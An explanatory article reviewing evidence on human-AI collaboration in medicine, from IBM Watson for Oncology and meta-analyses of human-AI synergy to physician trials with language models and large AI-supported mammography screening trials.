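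Watson's advice could still have been useful. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite a study in which a tumour board consulted Watson on difficult breast cancers. The board changed 5% of its decisions and followed treatment guidelines in 97% of cases instead of 89%. This would be augmentation if following the guidelines more closely was better for the patients. But Watson's recommendations drew on such guidelines, so doctors who took its advice would tend to follow them more often whether or not their patients benefited.

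A few studies looked at survival. In one, stomach cancer patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. But doctors often depart from standard treatment when a patient is too frail for it, and frail patients tend to die sooner whatever treatment they receive. Wu and colleagues raise a similar problem with a bowel cancer study, in which patients with advanced disease had worse survival and their treatment agreed with Watson's advice less often. Statistical adjustment can help only with differences between patients that were recorded.

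### The internal documents and the end of the product

In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents about Watson, and *Fortune* covered the report in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018). According to the documents, Watson had made unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations, partly because it was trained on a small number of hypothetical patients instead of real ones. A doctor who invents a patient also chooses the patient's complications, so a machine trained on such cases may never encounter the awkward combinations found in real patients.

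In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with the drug bevacizumab, which can cause fatal bleeding, for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said this came from a test of the system and was not advice about a real patient. But the Bumrungrad panel later rejected the same drug, partly because of the bleeding risk, when Watson recommended it for a real patient with advanced lung cancer. The patient's doctors had already chosen a treatment without it.

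IBM responded to STAT's report by saying it had improved Watson based on new evidence and feedback from hospitals. No published reports describe a patient being harmed by Watson's advice. This is somewhat reassuring, because doctors made the final decisions and could reject a dangerous suggestion, but it is weak evidence of safety. A cancer patient's death after a poorly chosen treatment may look like the normal course of the disease, and no study was set up to count such cases.

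In August 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects, according to a summary on Slashdot. Some had found that the tools added little, and Watson was sometimes inaccurate. IBM accused the newspaper of distorting and ignoring facts. IBM no longer sells Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 it sold much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

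### From a quiz to a clinic

Fitzgerald explained in the launch story that the medical products used the speed, database and language skill with which Watson had beaten the *Jeopardy!* champions. IBM had trained Watson for the quiz on old clues with known answers, but cancer care has no equivalent. A cancer patient receives one course of treatment, and nobody learns what would have happened with another. IBM used the judgement of doctors at one hospital in place of the missing answers, and Watson's quiz win was no evidence that this would work. Most researchers then tested the resulting system against the judgement of doctors at other hospitals.

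People still discuss Watson largely because it disappointed them, so the case can't show how often such claims are false. It is also a poor guide to current systems, which work differently and have done well against confirmed diagnoses. But researchers still use concordance to assess language models as cancer advisers. Wu and colleagues found 15 such studies, in which agreement ranged from 16% for an early version of ChatGPT to 93% for two newer models on prostate cancer. Even if that 93% means agreement on exactly the same treatment, the newer models could be up to seven percentage points more or less accurate than the tumour board.

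## Controlled experiments on people advised by a machine

A tumour board can agree with a machine without making better decisions because of it, so researchers measure the effect of advice by comparing people working alone, the machine alone, and people who see the machine's answer before giving their own, all on cases with known answers. They usually decide at random who gets the advice, because people who choose to use a machine may differ from those who don't.

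The machine's score when working alone can change the conclusion of an experiment. In one that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with a machine's advice. The machine alone was right 73% of the time, so the advice improved people's accuracy (augmentation), but people with advice still did worse than the machine alone (no synergy).

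### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three scores. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which described 106 experiments and yielded 370 separate results. To combine results measured on different scales, they converted each to Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison)/*s*

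Here *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary, and *J* is a correction for small samples that is slightly below 1. If the standard deviation is 10 points and the pair scores 2.3 points lower than the comparison, *g* is about −0.23.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
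| – where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the machine was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – tasks of deciding between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People often did better with a machine's advice than without it, an effect called augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, the effect size (*g* = 0.64) puts the average advised person ahead of about 74% of unadvised people. But on average there was no synergy, meaning that advised people did not outperform the better of the person or the machine working alone.

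Pairs did achieve synergy on average when the person was better than the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine. Part of the explanation may simply be that when people start ahead of the machine, any improvement counts as synergy. In a companion to the hotel experiment, people identified birds using the same interface and a machine that was again right 73% of the time. They scored 81% alone and 90% with advice. That nine-point gain was smaller than the 14 points gained on the hotel reviews, where people started so far behind the machine that they still finished below it.

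The result for creative tasks is less certain, because it rests on only 34 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. MIT Sloan, in *Humans and AI* (2024), told the press that combinations of people and AI were "often better" than either alone at many creative tasks. The average is too imprecise to confirm that, although the combinations did significantly better at creative tasks than at decisions. A plausible reason is that a person can supply the idea for a picture or document and leave the routine parts to the machine.

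In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Only three experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance. Their average *g* was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so they don't show whether dividing the work is better.

The individual results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular hospital. It is still good evidence against assuming that a person and a machine will do better together.

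### A test with a newer machine

These experiments predate most of the language models that people now use. A better model could give better advice, but it could also leave people with fewer mistakes to correct.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered factual knowledge, long documents, reasoning and detecting deception. The study excluded one group of questions that were too easy for the model, then compared scores on 952 test questions. The model answered 68.9% correctly, while the people's majority answer was correct on 49.9%.

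The researchers then used the model's and people's confidence to decide whose answer to accept for each question. The best accuracy this achieved was 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even perfect selection would have reached about 78%. Choosing by confidence fell far short of that because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

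Most participants were not experts in the subjects, and a specialist might have caught more of the model's mistakes. But GPT-5-mini is also well behind the best current models. The result gives little reason to think better machines have made synergy easier to achieve.

### Physicians working with language models

Several recent trials tested physicians on written cases. The table shows their scores with and without a language model, and the model's score alone. Only the two trials on diagnostic reasoning shared a marking scheme, so scores in different rows are generally not comparable. The first row gives medians and the others give averages.

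| Task | Physicians | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, standard GPT-4 | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Choosing tests and treatment, GPT-4 | 92 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, customized GPT-4 | 70 | 75% | 85% if the model went first, 82% if the physician did | 87% |
| Diagnosing rheumatic disease, Prof. Valmed | 82 | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

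*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial in the first row. The researchers gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, then chose a final diagnosis and the next steps. All could use their normal reference materials, and half could also use GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored two points higher, with an interval from four points lower to eight points higher.

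GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it, but this figure comes from three runs through six cases, and its confidence interval ranges from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined the model's instructions, whereas the physicians using it had to write their own. The marking scheme rewarded explanation as well as diagnosis, and Jonathan Chen, the paper's senior author, told Stanford HAI in *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2024) that people who feel they have the diagnosis may not bother to explain every step. The gap in diagnostic ability may therefore be much smaller than the gap in scores.

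The model was more useful when physicians had to choose tests and treatments. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. But graders gave points for reasonable suggestions and took none away for wrong ones, so a physician could score better by writing a longer answer. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* warns that the different results could come from the scoring, the information available or the way physicians used the model, rather than from a general advantage in treatment decisions.

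*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 instructed to work more like a colleague. The physician and the model each analysed the case, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticized each diagnosis. The cases and marking scheme were the same as in the first trial, but this time physicians with the model clearly did better than physicians without it. They still did not beat the model alone, which scored 87% on average, with a median of 89.5%.

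Everett and colleagues plausibly credit the new way of working for the improvement, but nobody randomly assigned physicians to the standard or the customized model. The two trials took place about a year apart, and far fewer physicians in the later trial were new to language models. The score without the model came from one group's answers before they saw the model's output, so some of that group's improvement could have come from reconsidering their answers.

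The rheumatology trial shows why a separate control group matters. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), researchers in Germany and Norway tested Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in the European Union. Physicians who used it were right 22% of the time beforehand and 33% afterwards. But physicians who used their usual resources finished at 35%, so the model gave no advantage in accuracy.

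Physicians using Prof. Valmed took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others. That would be a worthwhile improvement if their diagnoses really were equally good, but the trial used only three cases, all of rare or difficult diseases, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. After using the model, physicians were on average 57% confident in their diagnoses, but only 33% of the diagnoses were right. Such overconfidence might lead a busy doctor to stop investigating too soon.

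Synergy with a language model has occurred in at least one medical trial. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with a model diagnosed more accurately than both students without it and the model alone. The students with the model took 505 seconds per case, against 287 for the control group. The physicians who improved their treatment decisions also took longer, whereas those who used Prof. Valmed worked much faster and gained no accuracy. The trials differ in too many ways to show that the extra time caused the improvements, but a hospital that introduces a model mainly to save time should not assume that its doctors' decisions will also improve.

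### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

Stanford HAI explains the result of the first GPT-4 trial by saying that many physicians did not agree with the model's diagnosis or take it into account. They may have dismissed good advice, or written poor instructions and received worse advice than the researchers did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not test such explanations.

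In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) recruited 227 professional radiologists to measure how people use a machine's advice when reading chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the machine's estimated probabilities of disease added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. Some read the same patients with and without the machine's estimates, at least two weeks apart to reduce the effect of memory. The reference answer was the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

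The machine was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its advice did not improve their average performance. They did respond to it, since the average gap between their estimates and the machine's shrank by 18%. They just gave it too little weight. In the statistical model that fitted their behaviour best, their odds of disease after seeing the machine's estimate were approximately

(odds implied by the radiologist's own reading)^0.87 × (strength of the machine's evidence)^0.26.

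Someone who combined independent evidence correctly would use 1 for both exponents. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of disease at 1 to 1, and the machine's evidence should multiply them by 16. The odds should then be 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. With an exponent of 0.26, they rise only to about 2 to 1, or 67%.

People can also make the opposite mistake and follow advice that is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists classified mammograms after seeing suggestions that were sometimes deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

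Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after bad advice. These figures compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so some of the difference is the benefit of correct suggestions, not the harm of bad ones. But radiologists working alone would be very unlikely to misclassify four-fifths of the mammograms, so automation bias probably accounts for much of the fall in accuracy.

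In the rheumatology trial, the researchers found signs of substantial over-reliance on the machine and little under-reliance, while the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the machine too little weight. Telling physicians to trust machines more would therefore correct one error and worsen the other, so a hospital has to find out which mistake its own staff make.

### Counting the same evidence twice

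Agarwal and colleagues found that the machine's estimates made radiologists worse on some cases than they were without them. Giving good advice too little weight should not have this effect, because it only wastes some of the advice's value. The estimates helped when the machine was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who had been confident that the patient was well.

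The best explanation was that radiologists double counted, as Amin and colleagues describe in theory, by treating the machine's estimate as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray. Double counting can push a decision in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 40% chance. The machine examines the same shadow and estimates 30%. A radiologist who treats that as independent evidence will raise her own estimate, because 30% is well above 10%. But she has already counted the shadow, so the machine's lower estimate may be a reason to reduce hers.

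Radiologists seem to have made this mistake. When the machine gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, but combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

Access to the clinical history, which the machine lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. On a standard measure of how well a reader separates ill patients from healthy ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the machine scored 0.85 and a statistical combination of machine and radiologist scored 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, until radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the machine's advice or to the machine alone. Very few should go to a radiologist who sees the machine's estimate, although hospitals usually expect such tools to be used this way.

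### What has helped

Everett and colleagues compared physicians who answered before consulting a model, which seems like an obvious protection against automation bias, with physicians who saw the model's answer first. Total scores did not differ significantly, but physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Those who answered first improved these parts of their answer in 52 cases after consulting the model and made them worse in 12.

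The physician's answers also influenced the model when it saw them before giving its own, even though it had instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, but in only 3% when the model answered first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep the doctor's answer from the model until the model has given its own, even if the doctor answers first.

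People might also use advice better if they could learn when it is wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they worked. A typical experiment had one session of 30 cases and no practice.

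Explanations from the machine made no significant difference on average in the original meta-analysis, but their effect may have depended on whether people also received feedback. With explanations and no feedback, the average *g* for synergy was −0.31, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11. With both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30, but the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, included zero. Explanations may mainly make a machine more persuasive until people have learned which ones to believe.

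No experiment in the set varied only the feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result. Feedback would be slower in a hospital than in a laboratory, but a hospital could train its doctors on old cases with known outcomes, including some in which the machine was wrong.

The evidence for training people to use a language model is weaker. In the first GPT-4 trial, physicians who used such models more than once a month gained five points from access, while less frequent users gained nothing. Both estimates were very imprecise. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites newer work in which training seemed to help, though the trial it describes also found signs of over-reliance.

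Another approach is to let the machine remove bad options and leave the final choice to a person. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this with 1,600 people playing a wildfire-fighting game. At each turn, the machine scored every burning square the player could tackle, and the player could choose only from squares that scored close to the best. The researchers varied how close a score had to be, from a setting that left almost no choice to one that allowed every move.

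At the best setting, players did about 30% better than people without help and more than 2% better than the machine alone. They didn't have to judge when to trust the machine, because it had already removed the moves it rated lowest. But a person who knew a decisive fact the machine lacked couldn't act on it if the machine had removed the right choice. Doctors would need a way to restore the missing options.

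Xu and colleagues tried a gentler version on the questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about. People saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, and could still give a different answer. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%. This is technically synergy, but their lead over the model amounts to less than one of the 122 test questions. Nearly all the improvement came from adopting the model's correct suggestions, and accuracy did not improve significantly when the model was wrong.

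The same researchers also had the model split difficult questions into smaller ones and ask people about the parts it was unsure of. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on long reading passages but didn't help them detect deception. The model tended to break a conversation down by topic, which probably didn't make lies easier to notice.

### Written cases and paid volunteers

The physicians in the GPT-4 trials, like those compared with o1, worked from facts that someone else had collected. Everett and colleagues also reused the six cases from the first trial of diagnostic reasoning, which partly explains why GPT-4 scored similarly in the two trials.

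The physicians in those trials were also volunteers, mostly from university hospitals, who received between $100 and $200 for about an hour's work. People who volunteer for a study of AI may like AI more than their colleagues do. They may also take less care than they would with a real patient, or more care because they know someone is grading them. These effects could make advice look better or worse than it would in normal work.

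There is some evidence that participants in the radiology experiment tried as hard as they would in real practice. Agarwal and colleagues compared their readings with the original reports on the same patients, written when the results affected real care, and found no discernible difference in accuracy. Offering some participants extra money for accurate answers also made no significant difference.

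## Trials and pilots in live medical care

In a live trial, the machine's answers can affect patients' care, so researchers can count missed cancers, needless follow-up tests and, if the trial is large enough, deaths. This is a stronger test than a score on recorded cases because it shows whether better answers lead to better care.

Live use can also reveal faults in the machine. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of a Google system on 115,973 old mammograms (breast X-rays) from Britain's National Health Service. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each scan. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the old that the system's cut-off needed recalibrating.

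Bad outcomes are usually rare, so a trial that measures outcomes needs many patients. Breast screening suits such trials because huge numbers of women attend and many of the cancers it misses are found within a few years.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the scans that need only one radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers.

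In the AI-supported arm of the trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring below 10 went to one radiologist and the rest, about 7%, went to two. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans scoring 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were told to display only after looking at the scan themselves.

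The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the result. The table combines it with the earlier results and leaves out 19 women the researchers excluded.

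| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
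| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This is an impressive result for a country short of breast radiologists.

### What non-inferiority means

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to show that screening with AI was not much worse than screening without it. The researchers decided beforehand that "much worse" meant an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is just below 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the trial's standard for non-inferiority.

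The trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, because the same confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, which includes no change. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

The 12% reduction in later diagnoses was not statistically significant, as an expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly states. Some of the publicity was less careful. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI-supported screening "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, and the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI-supported group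 also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptions of the data.

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is hard to interpret. Cancers found at screening and interval cancers together totalled 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Apart from any difference due to chance, the other 65 must be cancers that ordinary screening would have found in a later round or cancers that would never have caused trouble. Finding either kind raises sensitivity, but treating a harmless cancer harms the woman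 without benefiting her.

The types of cancer found suggest that many of the 76 additional ones were worth finding. Of these, 53 were invasive, and the increase was mainly in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade. The next round of screening should provide more evidence, because if AI mostly found dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should turn up among the same women. Nobody has yet shown that screening with AI reduces deaths among them.

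### A radiologist still read every scan

In the MASAI trial, software determined how many radiologists would read each scan, but it never cleared or recalled a woman by itself. Two radiologists, the usual number, read each of the 342 scans that the software failed to analyse.

The radiologists also rejected much of what the machine flagged. It put 655 scans in its highest-risk group, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9%, so about 400 women were not recalled. If all 400 were healthy, recalling them would have increased false alarms by about half. Hernström and colleagues conclude that it is important to leave the final decision to radiologists. That is probably right, although the published totals don't show how many of the 400 later had cancer.

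MASAI therefore supports redistributing radiologists' work. It did not test removing them, because it had no group in which the machine worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the machine. Jessie Gommers, the *Lancet* paper's first author, told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

The trial used one AI system, one manufacturer's mammography equipment and 16 radiologists, nearly all with more than five years' experience. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez warns that results may differ with other equipment or less experienced readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the detection rates among the first 80,033 women as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. AI's lead was larger in the full trial, and Hernström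 and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use the system better or come to trust it more. A larger trial is starting in England and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Germany's screening study

PRAIM, a study within Germany's national screening programme, was more than four times the size of MASAI but did not assign women at random. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data on 461,818 women at 12 sites. The study used a system made by the German company Vara, and some of the authors were Vara staff.

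Vara's system tagged more than half the scans as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist called one of these suspicious scans clear, the software showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The prompt appears only after the radiologist has given an opinion, so it can't influence the first reading. Radiologists changed their minds 1,077 times after a prompt, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

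The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recall rates were similar. These rates are adjusted, and the unadjusted rates were closer, at 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software. Some used it for scans it tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI.

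The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis to give most weight to scans that could almost equally well have ended up in either group. Several checks gave similar answers, so the adjustment looks sound, but it is no substitute for random assignment. The additional cancers, about one per 1,000 women, also raise more concern about overtreatment than those in MASAI, because about 60% of them were in situ.

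### What if nobody read the normal scans?

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the scans tagged as normal. Reading work would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, but the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among those scans would have been missed.

The figure of 20 may be too low, because the normal tag could have made radiologists less careful. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 normal-tagged scans when at least one reader used the AI software, and 2.3 per 10,000 when neither did. Chance or the radiologists' choice of scans could explain the gap, but so could automation bias. If the higher rate is correct, the machine alone would have missed about 36 of these cancers, not 20, which is still far fewer than the 204 found through the safety net. Neither the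 20 nor the 36 includes cancers that both machine and radiologists missed, which only longer follow-up can reveal.

A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot came closer to testing this arrangement. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that scans from 31,301 women went through two processes in parallel. In the standard process, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, the machine cleared low-risk scans by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second process cut reading by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000.

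But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the trial failed its non-inferiority test on that measure. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* mistakenly reports that the trial passed, but gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5%. The difference is about seven more recalls for each additional cancer found, which many women might think worthwhile if the cancer was dangerous. Radiologists still read every scan in the standard process, so the trial did not show what happens to women when no radiologist reads their scans.

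### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of academic training and a year's internship. As the officer types notes, Penda's AI Consult tool sends them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. A green tick means the tool has found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can ignore. A red alert requires the officer to read and acknowledge a warning before continuing, but the officer still makes every decision.

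*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers, some of whom had the AI tool and some of whom did not. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The authors worked for Penda, OpenAI and the county government. The doctors judged care from written notes, which the tool prompted officers to improve, so some of the gain may reflect better record-keeping rather than better care.

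In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) says this combined measure included death and unresolved symptoms. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%).

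After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had slightly more failures before adjustment. Adjustment can reverse the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. Given the trial's results, a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

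The officers' recorded decisions did improve. When a panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool. This improvement had no clear effect on patients, perhaps partly because many conditions in primary care get better by themselves, as Alastair Denniston, another author of the trial, points out in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

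The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases. At least 521 of these must have been among the 805 in which officers did not fully follow the advice. Some officers may have known something about the patient that they had not written down, but this is unlikely to explain most of the cases.

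The trial found no sign that the tool harmed anyone. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or went into hospital, too few to rule out rare harm. At four US cents per patient, the tool would be worth using even if it helped only a few people.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

In Sweden, Germany and Kenya, a clinician could reject any of the machine's suggestions. Some other systems complete part of the work without a clinician checking the result. The oldest example is screening for diabetic eye disease, which can damage the retina before a patient notices symptoms. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, for use in clinics with no eye specialist. A member of staff photographs the patient's eyes, and the software produces a recommendation either to see a specialist or to be tested again in 12 months.

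Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system on 819 patients in primary care. It had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, measured against a specialist centre that used more detailed images. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the disease, those rates would produce about 84 false alarms and 13 misses. An eye doctor will catch the false alarms, but because nobody reviews the misses, the main protection for the missed patients is next year's test. This is reasonable for a disease that usually develops slowly, provided that patients come back.

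The main benefit may be that more people get tested at all. In a randomised trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), every young patient offered the machine's test at a diabetes clinic completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. The trial measured completed exams and follow-up, not eyesight. A specialist may be more accurate than the machine, but can only help patients who go to the appointment.

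### Chest X-rays with no radiologist's report

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some chest X-rays by itself. It issues final reports only for X-rays it rates as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. If it leaves a normal X-ray to the radiologist, the radiologist spends some extra time reading it, but if it wrongly clears an abnormal one, the mistake may go unnoticed unless the patient's own doctor looks at the image, the hospital audits a sample or the patient returns with worse symptoms.

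Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested an AI system on old X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, far fewer than the radiologists had missed in their original reports. It missed so few because it used a strict standard for clearing X-rays, which also meant it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. Letting it report those 120 would have cut the radiologists' chest X-ray work by about 8%. The test shows that a machine can be very good at picking out the easiest cases, but no patient's care depended on its reports.

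### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval. *Politico* reported at the launch that the pilot covers about 190 common drugs, for patients already taking them, and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention disorders and injections. The software asks the patient questions, then renews the prescription or passes the request to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software handles that class alone.

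The machine therefore doesn't choose a first treatment, but it must detect when an existing one is no longer suitable. A patient whose kidneys have begun to fail may feel well, so even honest answers may not reveal the problem. The initial review of the first 250 renewals should catch common mistakes, but if one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 78% chance that the review will include no dangerous ones.

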